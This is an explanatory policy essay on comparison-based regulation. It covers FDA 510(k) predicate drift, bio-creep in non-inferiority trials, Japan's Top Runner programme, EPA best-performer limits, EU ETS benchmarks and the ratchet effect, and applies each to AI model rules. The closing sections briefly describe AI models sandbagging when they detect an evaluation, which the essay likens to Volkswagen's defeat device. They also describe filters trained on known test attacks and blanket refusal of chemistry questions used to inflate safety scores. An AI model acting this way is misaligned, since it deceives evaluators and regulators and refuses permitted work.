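Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the ASR XL back more than five decades through 95 other devices, including 52 cups and 15 heads and sleeves. The ancestry has many branches, so the ASR XL was fewer than 95 steps from its oldest ancestor. Three hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash, were at the root. Their makers had discontinued them long before 2008 because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other hips.

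In addition to drift, the ASR XL had a "split predicate", as RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) explains. Its surface, metal-on-metal joint and large ball each resembled a feature of an earlier device, but no earlier device had combined all three. Even a short chain of comparisons can therefore leave a danger undetected if it comes from the combination of features.

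Australia's joint registry reported a high rate of repeat surgery in September 2008, two months after the American clearance. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the rate at about 13% within five years, more than four times the average for hip replacements. DePuy withdrew the device in Australia in 2009, citing falling demand, and recalled it worldwide in 2010. About 93,000 patients had by then received an ASR hip, counting those with an older version that resurfaces the joint, according to *Living with a recalled implant*. Ardaugh and colleagues think a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, since it was visible in the Australian data after nine months.

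A recall does not necessarily stop companies from using a device as a predicate. UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) notes that a voluntarily recalled device remained eligible unless the FDA had ordered it off the market or a court had found it mislabelled or otherwise unlawful. A manufacturer that quickly withdrew a bad product could therefore leave it available as a predicate for other devices.

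#### Criticism and replies

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to review the 510(k) system. In 2011, the institute's committee concluded that the system "cannot be transformed" into a safety review while companies can get clearance by matching any previously cleared device. The committee recommended replacing it with a system that assesses safety and effectiveness before sale and continues to monitor them afterwards.

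The committee complained that the available data were too poor to show how safe the cleared devices were. It did not claim that most of them were unsafe. It saw no public health crisis and thought that long use in hospitals gave some confidence in the older devices.

The industry group AdvaMed responded that the conclusions "do not deserve serious consideration", as MD+DI's *Epic fail IOM disappoints 510ks not doing its job* reports. By September, AdvaMed said the report contained valuable observations but still strongly opposed abandoning 510(k), according to a statement quoted in Health Imaging's *AdvaMed maintains opposition to IOM 510(k) report*. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, also wanted to keep the system. In California Healthline's *IOM Says FDA Should Overhaul 510(k) Medical Device Approval Process*, he said many of the findings matched changes the agency was already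 making.

A lawyer quoted by MD+DI pointed to 35 years of successful use. This reply doesn't answer the committee's objection, because nobody could tell how successful those years had been without good data on how devices perform after sale.

#### Recalls since then

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (January 2023) examined 156 devices that had a class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. Of the 127 devices whose predicates it identified, 56 (44%) had used a predicate with a class I recall. Compared with matched controls, devices with such predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a class I recall later. Of the 156 recalled devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 newer ones, and 50 of those 104 had at least one descendant with a class I recall.

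*Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart, Sen and colleagues, 2023) studied 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. Companies later recalled 11.4% of them for serious or moderate problems. Such a recall was 9.3 percentage points more likely for devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls than for devices whose predicates had none, but only 0.8% of devices had predicates with that many. Devices with more predicates also had slightly more recalls, which would make sense if split predicates are risky.

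Neither study proves that a bad predicate causes a recall, because some kinds of device are riskier than others, and a device and its predicate are usually of the same kind. But a regulator can treat a recalled predicate as a reason for closer examination without knowing the cause.

Full approval might not have prevented all of these recalls. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes a study of 193 high-risk devices that had gone through the stricter process. Most characteristics of the devices and their clinical studies did not predict recalls, so the researchers emphasised monitoring after sale.

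#### Retiring old predicates

The FDA has tried to reduce the number of eligible predicates. Between 2012 and 2018 it moved 1,477 devices into the high-risk class, according to the law firm WSGR, which made them ineligible as predicates. In November 2018 it announced that it was considering a public list of devices that had relied on old predicates, starting with predicates more than ten years old (Healio, *FDA announces plans to modernize 510(k) pathway for medical devices*, 2018). It was also working on proposals to retire some older predicates.

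Age is a poor way to choose which predicates to retire. The FDA said that an old predicate does not make a new device unsafe. Everhart and colleagues found slightly fewer recalls when a device's newest predicate was older, perhaps because problems with an older product have had time to emerge. An age limit would force companies to use newer predicates with shorter track records. It also wouldn't stop new devices from being linked to very old ones through a series of comparisons, since a recent predicate can have a very old ancestor.

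The agency also proposed a "Safety and Performance Based Pathway", under which a company would show that its device meets fixed performance criteria. *Statement From the FDA on Transformative New Steps* describes this as an alternative to substantial equivalence for low- and moderate-risk devices. Fixed criteria prevent drift, but someone has to write them for each type of device, which is hard for a product unlike any before it. As long as both routes remain open, a company whose device would fail the criteria can also choose the comparison instead.

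### Trials that ask whether a treatment is "not much worse"

A company with a new active ingredient has to show that its drug works. If an effective treatment for a serious illness already exists, it is usually unethical to give some patients a placebo, so researchers compare the new drug with the existing one. A non-inferiority trial tests whether the new drug is worse than the existing one by more than a set margin. Doctors may accept a small loss of effectiveness if the new drug is easier to take or has fewer side effects.

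Suppose the current treatment succeeds in 90% of patients and the margin is 2 percentage points. A new treatment that succeeds in 88% could win approval and become the next reference. A second could then be approved at 86%, and a third at 84%. Statisticians call this decline "bio-creep". If researchers had compared all three with the original treatment, the limit would have remained at 88%.

The full decline is very unlikely. A trial typically has a 2.5% chance of passing a treatment exactly at the margin, so three such treatments in a row would all pass about once in 64,000 attempts. A slower decline is more plausible, because a large trial will often pass a treatment only 1 percentage point worse. Three such approvals in a row would reduce the success rate to 87%.

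*Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (Everson-Stewart and Emerson, 2010) simulated 1,000 series of trials for each set of assumptions to estimate how often a series leads to an ineffective drug. The first drug in each series reduced the rate of deaths or other serious events by a third compared with a placebo. Ten more trials then each tested a new drug against an approved one, and the new drug had to keep at least half of the older one's benefit. A drug counted as ineffective if it reduced the event rate by about 9% or less. The table shows the highest estimates.

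| Assumption | Series that approved an ineffective drug | Series that approved a harmful drug |
|---|---|---|
| Each drug works equally well in every trial | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| The share of patients who can benefit varies at random | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| That share falls steadily from 95% to 45% | 16.3% | 4.9% |
| The share falls, and researchers ignore the uncertainty about the reference drug's effect | 48% | 36% |

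In the first row, the rate was at most 0.6% unless the typical new drug was much weaker than the original. Drift is rare when conditions are stable and researchers use sound methods. It becomes more common when the reference drug no longer works as well as it did in its own trial, because matching it then proves little. Even with correct statistical methods, the rate reached 23% in one case where new drugs also tended to be slightly worse than the current reference.

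Series that went wrong had often started with an overestimate of the first drug's benefit, which made every later comparison too easy. But a company gained almost nothing by choosing the reference that gave a useless drug the best chance. To do better, it would have had to know which approved drug was weaker than it had appeared in trials. Device makers have an easier task because they can see an old device's design and pick the predicates that suit them.

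Real trials often have wider margins than in the example above. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, collected 174 trials and found a median margin of 10 percentage points for yes-or-no outcomes such as cure. If 69% of the treatments entering such trials are worse than the reference, as they assumed, a treatment that passed the median trial would still have a 56% chance of being worse. This figure depends heavily on the assumption and includes treatments that are only trivially worse, but it suggests that many margins screen out too few inferior treatments.

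Poorly run trials worsen the problem because they make treatments look alike. If 10% of patients switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%, according to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*. A larger trial would not correct this error.

A regulator can limit drift without returning to placebos. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin partly on the reference drug's original placebo-controlled trials. A new drug then has to keep some of the benefit measured in those trials.

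### Choices for an AI rule

Some AI products already get approval by comparison. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* reports that nearly all AI-enabled medical devices in the United States went through 510(k), which compares a new device with an existing one, and that many had little or no clinical evaluation. The EU's Code of Practice also uses comparison when it exempts developers of general-purpose models from some safety tests.

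Any such rule should compare each new model with one that has had the full tests, as the Code generally does. Developers release new versions every few months, so a chain of comparisons could grow much faster than it did for artificial hips. The rule should also require a single reference for the whole product. Otherwise a developer could cite one model for its hacking ability, another for its access to tools and a third for its safeguards, although nobody had tested the combination. A single published reference, like the one in the European benchmark study, would also stop developers from choosing whichever reference was most convenient.

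Regulators need to set a number for the margin and a rule for handling uncertainty. Suppose a new model may score at most 5 percentage points above the reference on a test of dangerous knowledge, and both models get about half the questions right. With 50 questions, the 90% confidence interval for the difference extends about 16 points either way. If the developer has to show that the whole interval is below 5 points, it needs roughly 540 questions even when the two scores are equal. If it only has to show no statistically significant difference, it has the best chance of passing when it asks very few questions.

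Adding questions to a badly designed test doesn't fix it. If the test gives both models poor tools, both may score low even if their abilities differ greatly. Similarly, patients who switch treatments during a clinical trial can hide a difference between the treatments. The regulator could prescribe the test procedure and require the developer to report the results of every run, including unfavorable ones.

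Regulators can learn less from even a good comparison of AI models than from one of generic drugs. A generic contains the same active ingredient as its reference, so similar blood levels are strong evidence of similar effects. But two AI models with the same score on one test may differ greatly in abilities that nobody tested. In this way a new model is more like a new device, and comparison is safest for small modifications of a model that evaluators already know well.

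The rule also has to provide for the loss of a reference. Generic drug makers must keep samples of the generic and the reference drug from their studies for five years. The rule could similarly require an AI developer to preserve the reference model's weights, because a model available only online can change or disappear. If evaluators later find that the reference is dangerous, the regulator should be able to disqualify it even if its developer has already withdrawn it. A public record of which models relied on it would show which approvals to re-examine.

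## Emission limits set by the best performers

Some environmental rules push a whole industry towards its best performers. The reference is whichever products or plants lead when officials collect the data, rather than one named product, as with generic drugs. Japan uses such rules for the energy use of appliances and cars, the United States for toxic air pollution, and the EU for the free emission allowances it gives to industry. All three schemes keep the resulting number fixed for years at a time, and American regulators rarely have to recalculate it.

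### Japan's Top Runner programme

In the 1990s, Japanese officials worried that new appliances were no longer more efficient than the ones they replaced, according to *The Top Runner policy concept* (Nordqvist, 2007). Japan responded in 1999 with the Top Runner programme. Officials base the target for each product category on the most efficient product on the market and usually give manufacturers three to twelve years to meet it, according to the appliance information site bigEE. By the deadline, the products that each manufacturer sells in the category must meet the target on average.

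Suppose the best air conditioner on sale delivers 5.0 units of cooling per unit of electricity, and officials expect technology to improve by 5%. The target is then 5.25. A manufacturer that sells 60,000 units rated 5.6 and 40,000 rated 4.8 has an average of 5.28, so it passes and can keep selling the weaker model. The IEA's *Top Runner Programme* gives this flexibility as the reason for using an average.

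The United Nations' *Top Runner Program* describes officials testing every product on sale in a category. For cars, manufacturers supply some of the data. In 2016 Mitsubishi Motors admitted giving the authorities false road-resistance figures for about 625,000 minicars, which made the cars look more efficient than they were.

The target stays the same until officials review the category again. For small wall-mounted air conditioners, they set one target for 2004 and a new one for 2010. The products used as the reference can be old by the time the limit takes effect. According to *Japan*, an entry on TransportPolicy.net, the best trucks and buses of 2002 determined limits that became fully enforceable only in 2015.

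An APEC presentation lists escalating penalties for missing a target: a recommendation, a public announcement, an order, and a fine of up to about a million yen. That fine is trivial for a large manufacturer, so the programme relies mainly on companies' concern for their reputation.

ECCJ (2006), Japan's energy conservation centre, compared the first results with the official forecasts.

| Product | Period | Forecast improvement | Actual improvement |
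|---|---|---|---|
| Televisions | 1997–2003 | 16.4% | 25.7% |
| Video recorders | 1997–2003 | 58.7% | 73.6% |
| Air conditioners | 1997–2004 | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Refrigerators | 1998–2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Freezers | 1998–2004 | 22.9% | 29.6% |
| Petrol cars | 1995–2004 | 23.0% by 2010 | 22.0% |

By 2004, cars had almost reached their efficiency forecast for 2010. These figures show that efficiency rose quickly, but not how much it would have risen without the programme. The forecast may also have been too cautious. A widely quoted estimate that Top Runner had saved 27.1 terawatt-hours by 2009 is weaker evidence still because, as bigEE notes, it assumes that products met their targets.

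### The best 12% under the US Clean Air Act

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to limit toxic air pollutants according to the health risk they posed. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears most challenges to EPA rules, has explained that progress was slow, partly because nobody could be sure which pollutants were dangerous. In 1990 Congress listed nearly 200 pollutants and told the agency to base limits on what the cleanest plants already achieved. Congress wanted plants to pollute no worse than "their best performing peers", according to a ruling quoted by the D.C. Circuit (2024).

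For existing plants, the limit must be at least as strict as the average of the best-performing 12% for which the EPA has data. If an industry has fewer than 30 plants, the agency uses the best five, as EPA (2016) explains in a court filing. A new plant must at least match the best-controlled similar plant. The EPA cannot consider cost when it calculates these minimums, but it does when it decides whether to set stricter limits.

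In an industry with 50 plants, the best 12% are six plants. If they emit 1, 1.5, 2, 2, 2.5 and 3 units of mercury per tonne of product, the limit can be no looser than their average, 2, for existing plants and the lowest figure, 1, for new ones. Two of the six would have to reduce their emissions. In practice the EPA allows for variation in a plant's emissions over time, which makes the limit somewhat looser.

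The agency makes this calculation separately for each pollutant. The six best plants for mercury may not be the six best for lead, so the combined limits can be stricter than any existing plant achieves. An AI rule that took the best score on each benchmark from a different model would likewise set a combined standard that no single model had met.

The EPA once used a more lenient method, which the D.C. Circuit described in 2007. The agency identified the typical pollution control technology among the best 12% of plants, then based the limit on the worst-performing plant that used it. If one badly run plant with the typical filter emitted 8 units, the limit would have been based on 8 instead of 2. The court had rejected this method in 2001 because a plant can have the same equipment as the best plants and still perform worse.

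#### Incomplete data

The data comes largely from the plants. In 2011, for example, the EPA sent questions to pulp and paper manufacturers, and all of them replied. But a small error in the data on a leading plant can affect the whole industry, as happened with a 2024 rule for steel mills. The rule limited the visible pollution that mills could release when they deliberately opened a pressure valve on a blast furnace. The EPA had based the limit on the best-performing mills, but its data was incomplete, and further measurements from one of those mills showed more pollution. The agency concluded that most mills probably could not comply in time and postponed the deadline to April 2027. The D.C. Circuit upheld the delay in *Clean Air Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026).

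That rule covers only eight mills, so the best five make up more than half of the industry. With so few plants, a limit based on the "best performers" comes close to one based on the average.

### Whether the American minimum has to move

The EPA must review each standard at least every eight years and "revise as necessary", taking into account developments in practices, processes and technology. Environmental groups argued that this required the agency to find the new best 12% and recalculate the minimum. The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument in *NRDC v. EPA* (2008). In *Association of Battery Recyclers v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2013), the groups replied that the 2008 rejection was only a passing remark, since the EPA had not revised anything in the earlier case. The court held that it was a binding part of the decision. It rejected the argument again in *Nat'l Assoc. for Surface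 Finishing v. EPA* (2015).

The EPA therefore does not have to recalculate a minimum it has already set, which makes the American minimum closer to a frozen reference than a moving one. In the mercury example, if the best six plants cut their average from 2 units to 0.5 over eight years, the limit could lawfully stay at 2 if the agency reasonably decided that no revision was necessary.

When the EPA reviews a standard, it does not have to recalculate the minimum for a pollutant it already limits, but it must calculate one for a pollutant it overlooked. In *Louisiana Environmental Action Network v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2020), environmental groups challenged a review of pulp mill standards that had never covered several of the pollutants the mills emit. Two of the three D.C. Circuit judges held that the EPA must add the missing limits during the review, using the best-performer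 method.

The EPA can still choose to tighten a limit. In 2012 it cut the lead emission limit for battery recycling plants from 2.0 to 0.2 milligrams per cubic metre, after reviewing both the technology and the remaining health risks. But a later administration can undo a discretionary change. In 2024 the EPA tightened its standards for power plants in three ways, including a stricter limit on particles that carry toxic metals. In February 2026 it rescinded all three changes and restored the 2012 standards (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program). The agency now says that when it decides whether a revision is "necessary", it may ask whether stricter limits would "meaningfully" protect public health (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 2026). In 2013 the court held only that the EPA did not have to consider this.

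According to the EPA, power plants emitted 86% less mercury in 2017 than in 2010. The 2012 standards did not cause all of that fall, because some of it came from coal plants that closed or switched to gas, which had become cheap.

### Free allowances in the EU

Factories and power stations in the EU emissions trading system must surrender one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. To keep industry from moving abroad, the EU gives many factories some of their allowances free. The amount is roughly the factory's output multiplied by a benchmark based on the most efficient 10% of installations making the same product. A factory that emits more than the benchmark must buy the difference, while one that emits less can sell its surplus. *Commission presents updated EU Emissions Trading System benchmarks* (European Commission, 2026) describes this as a reward for the most efficient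 installations.

Factories report their data to national governments, which pass it to the Commission for checking. The original benchmarks reflected 2007 and 2008, and the Commission has updated them twice. At each update it compares the best 10% with the original benchmark, works out an average annual reduction, and projects it forward to the middle of the period in which the new value will apply. Each annual rate is a percentage of the original value. The law also limits how fast a benchmark can fall:

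| Period | Data from | Annual reduction | Total reduction from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2025 | 2016 and 2017 | 0.2% to 1.6% | 3% to 24% over 15 years |
| 2026–2030 | 2021 and 2022 | 0.3% to 2.5% | 6% to 50% over 20 years |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1412* (2026) lists the values for 2026 to 2030. Three of its 54 benchmarks show how the limits work. The figures are in tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of product, or per terajoule for heat.

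| | Original benchmark | Best 10% in 2021–22 | Measured annual reduction | Rate applied | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot metal (for steel) | 1.328 | 1.360 | None: emissions rose | 0.3% | 1.248 |
| Grey cement clinker | 0.766 | 0.689 | 0.72% | 0.72% | 0.656 |
| Heat | 62.3 | 7.2 | 6.3% | 2.5% | 31.2 |

A cement plant that makes a million tonnes of clinker and emits 800,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide would get 656,000 free allowances and have to buy 144,000. Even a plant with the same output whose emissions matched the average of the best 10% would have to buy 33,000, because the benchmark is based on the assumption that the best plants have kept improving since 2022. Plants will get fewer free allowances than these figures suggest because the EU is gradually replacing them with a charge on imports. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) says the charge does not yet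 cover every exposed industry.

The benchmark for hot metal fell even though the best plants had become slightly worse. The benchmark for heat is still more than four times what the best producers emit, because the law limits how fast it can fall. Many of these producers burn biomass, whose emissions the system counts as zero, and not every factory could do the same. The maximum annual rate of reduction therefore protects slower firms when a few leaders improve much faster, and the minimum rate keeps some pressure on an industry whose leaders have stopped improving.

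Industries have still objected to the speed of the cuts. Free allowances were expected to fall by more than 16% on average in 2026, and the heat and fuel benchmarks by 34% each, according to Refindustry's *EU updates ETS free-allocation benchmarks for 2026-2030* (2026). The Commission has proposed loosening those two benchmarks from 2027, which would give industry around 80 million extra allowances (proposal summarised in the European Parliament's *EU Emissions Trading System*). A formula based on the best performers also leaves plenty of room for lobbying over what to count. Agence Europe's *European Commission revises benchmark values* reports that the Commission kept emissions from purchased electricity in the calculation for 14 products, which raised their benchmarks and was worth about €4 billion to industry over five years.

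The best cement plants cut their emissions per tonne by about 10% in 14 years. The data doesn't show how much the benchmark contributed, because a plant that emits less also needs fewer allowances, which saves it their market price whatever the benchmark is.

### The ratchet effect

If officials use this year's best performance to set a later standard, a firm may have a reason not to do its best. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analysed this problem for a business whose targets depend on its own past results. The business earns a bonus for each unit of output above its target, but its next target rises by some fraction of that excess. Managers have to weigh the immediate bonus against having harder targets later.

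If b is the bonus per unit, λ is the fraction added to the next target, and r is the interest rate from one period to the next, an extra unit of output is worth:

b × r / (r + λ)

With a bonus of 100, an annual interest rate of 10% and half of any excess added to the next year's target, an extra unit is worth only about 17, so the business still gains from working harder, but much less than the full bonus. If targets are updated every five years instead, the interest rate per period is about 61% and the extra unit is worth 55. Longer gaps between updates leave a standard more outdated, but they also give businesses less reason to hold back.

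An industry-wide standard differs from Weitzman's case because each firm has only partial influence on it. Suppose 50 plants make a product and one of the five that make up the best 10% cuts its emissions by 10 kilograms per tonne. The average of the five falls by 2 kilograms, which lowers the next benchmark by about 2.9 kilograms under the EU's projection, so the plant keeps most of the gain. But if one company owned all five plants and made the same cut in each, the benchmark would fall by about 14 kilograms. In the next period, the company would lose more free allowances on those plants than the cuts saved it. The ratchet effect is therefore strongest when a few companies control the plants that set the benchmark.

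Lawmakers can weaken the effect by leaving a new technology out of the calculation. The EU gives allowances under the hot metal benchmark to steelmakers that use direct reduction, a cleaner way to make iron, but ignores their results when it updates the benchmark. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) reports that Japan similarly left out cars with alternative power trains when it set fuel economy targets. Companies could invest in the new technology without making the standard stricter for their conventional products.

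#### Do firms hold back?

The clearest evidence comes from experiments. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found that workers substantially limited their output when employers could respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers introduced competition in the labour market.

Evidence from real companies is less clear. Wim Van der Stede, an accounting professor who took part in a survey of bonus plans at 666 businesses and divisions, wrote for the LSE that managers who meet or beat their targets can enjoy fairly easy targets for a while. Companies that allow this put less pressure on managers now in return for more honest effort. *The Ratchet Effect*, a study using surveys of senior managers from 2011 to 2019, warns that earlier statistical tests could detect a ratchet effect where none existed.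 A rise in targets after a good year does not prove that any manager held back effort to avoid it.

Top Runner is a harder test because a single product can set the target for a whole industry. Refrigerator makers far exceeded the forecast for 2004, so they had reason to expect that officials would use those results to set a stricter target. Yet from 2005 to 2010, average consumption fell by 43%, from 572 to 326 kilowatt-hours a year, when a study had forecast a fall of 21%. If fear of the next target had been the main influence, the companies would probably have stayed closer to the forecast. Some could still have delayed their best models until after officials chose the reference product, which the averages would not show.

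One likely reason for the good results is that customers reward efficient products immediately. Another is that a stricter standard hurts a leader's competitors more than the leader. In the 2013 case, the battery recycling company RSR went to court to make the EPA set tougher limits on its rivals, rather than hiding what clean plants could do. The judges refused to hear that part of its challenge because the Clean Air Act does not protect a company's interest in burdening its competitors.

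### Heavier cars and cheating software

Japan sets a separate fuel economy target for each weight class, with easier targets for heavier cars. Under the standard for 2010, a petrol car weighing 1,250 kilograms had a target of 16.0 kilometres per litre. At 1,266 kilograms the target dropped to 13.0, so a manufacturer could make compliance much easier by adding 16 kilograms.

Ito and Sallee tested whether manufacturers did this, using government data on every new model configuration sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between about 1,100 and 1,700 a year. More than twice as many cars sat exactly at each threshold as at the weights around it, whereas without the rule the number would be expected to change smoothly with weight. When the government introduced new weight classes in 2009, the clusters moved to the new thresholds, which makes it very hard to argue that buyers simply liked cars of certain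 weights.

Ito and Sallee estimate from the size of the clusters that manufacturers made 10% of vehicles heavier in response to the policy, by 110 kilograms on average. They counted model configurations without weighting them by sales, so the share of cars on the road could be higher or lower. The extra weight increases fuel use and makes crashes more dangerous for other people. They roughly estimate the cost at around $1 billion a year.

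A single target for all cars would have been very expensive for makers of large ones, so regulators used weight classes to make the cost of compliance more equal. But in a later version of the study, Ito and Sallee attribute 30% of the policy's total regulatory cost to the distortion in weight. They find that a single target would work better if companies that did better than the target could sell credits to those that fell short. Replacing the steps with a smooth slope would remove the clusters, but manufacturers would still gain something from every added kilogram.

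Volkswagen used software to evade a fixed emission limit. American rules allowed its diesel cars to emit 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, regardless of how much other cars emitted. The software, known as a defeat device, recognised an official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the pattern of speeds. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where some models emitted up to 40 times the limit. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy in 2014 by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

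Measurement was a weak point of both the moving and the fixed standard. The Japanese manufacturers legally and openly changed a real feature of the car to qualify for an easier target. Volkswagen broke the law and made its cars run differently only during tests. Officials can redraw weight classes using sales data, but no choice of threshold would have stopped Volkswagen, so the authorities had to start testing cars on the road. An AI model that sandbags when it detects an evaluation works like the defeat device, except that its developer wants a worse result instead of a better one.

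### Pulling up laggards or burdening leaders

Emission limits based on the best performers require the firms furthest behind to approach the leaders. AI rules like the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities also compare developers with the best, but they create nearly opposite incentives because they add duties only for developers that match the leaders.

| | Emission rule | AI rule for the most advanced models |
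|---|---|---|
| Who has to do more | Firms far behind the leaders | Developers level with the leaders |
| How a firm wants to look | As clean as possible | Less capable than it is |
| When a leader improves | Its rivals may face a stricter standard | Its rivals may lose their duties |
| When a leader hides its best result | The standard may be too lenient | The rule may cover too many weaker models |

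A clean steel mill that cuts its emissions further can gain an advantage if the standard then tightens for its competitors. By contrast, a leading AI developer that improves its models keeps its own duties and may free its rivals from theirs.

The reversal arises because regulators want every plant to be as clean as the cleanest, but do not want every AI model to be as capable as the most capable. The environmental design would suit AI better if it compared developers' safeguards instead of their models' capabilities. A fixed threshold could determine which developers the law covers, and those developers would then have to protect their models about as well as the best performers do.

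When an industry has so few companies, the minimum depends heavily on how many of them are in the reference group. For example, suppose five covered developers block 99.5%, 99%, 97%, 92% and 85% of attempts to get help with a weapon in a standard test. A minimum set at the average of the best three would be 98.5%, and three of the five would have to improve. If the law copied the American rule for small industries and used the best five, the minimum would fall to 94.5%, because the average would include every developer, even the worst.

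Such a rule would restore developers' incentive to look good, so regulators would have to watch for inflated results instead of sandbagging. A developer could score 100% by refusing every question about chemistry, so the test would also have to count wrongly refused questions. A developer could also train its filter on the known test attacks, which would make the model safe only during testing, just as Volkswagen's cars were clean only on the test stand. With only a handful of developers, each would know that improving its filter this year could raise the minimum it has to meet at the next update.
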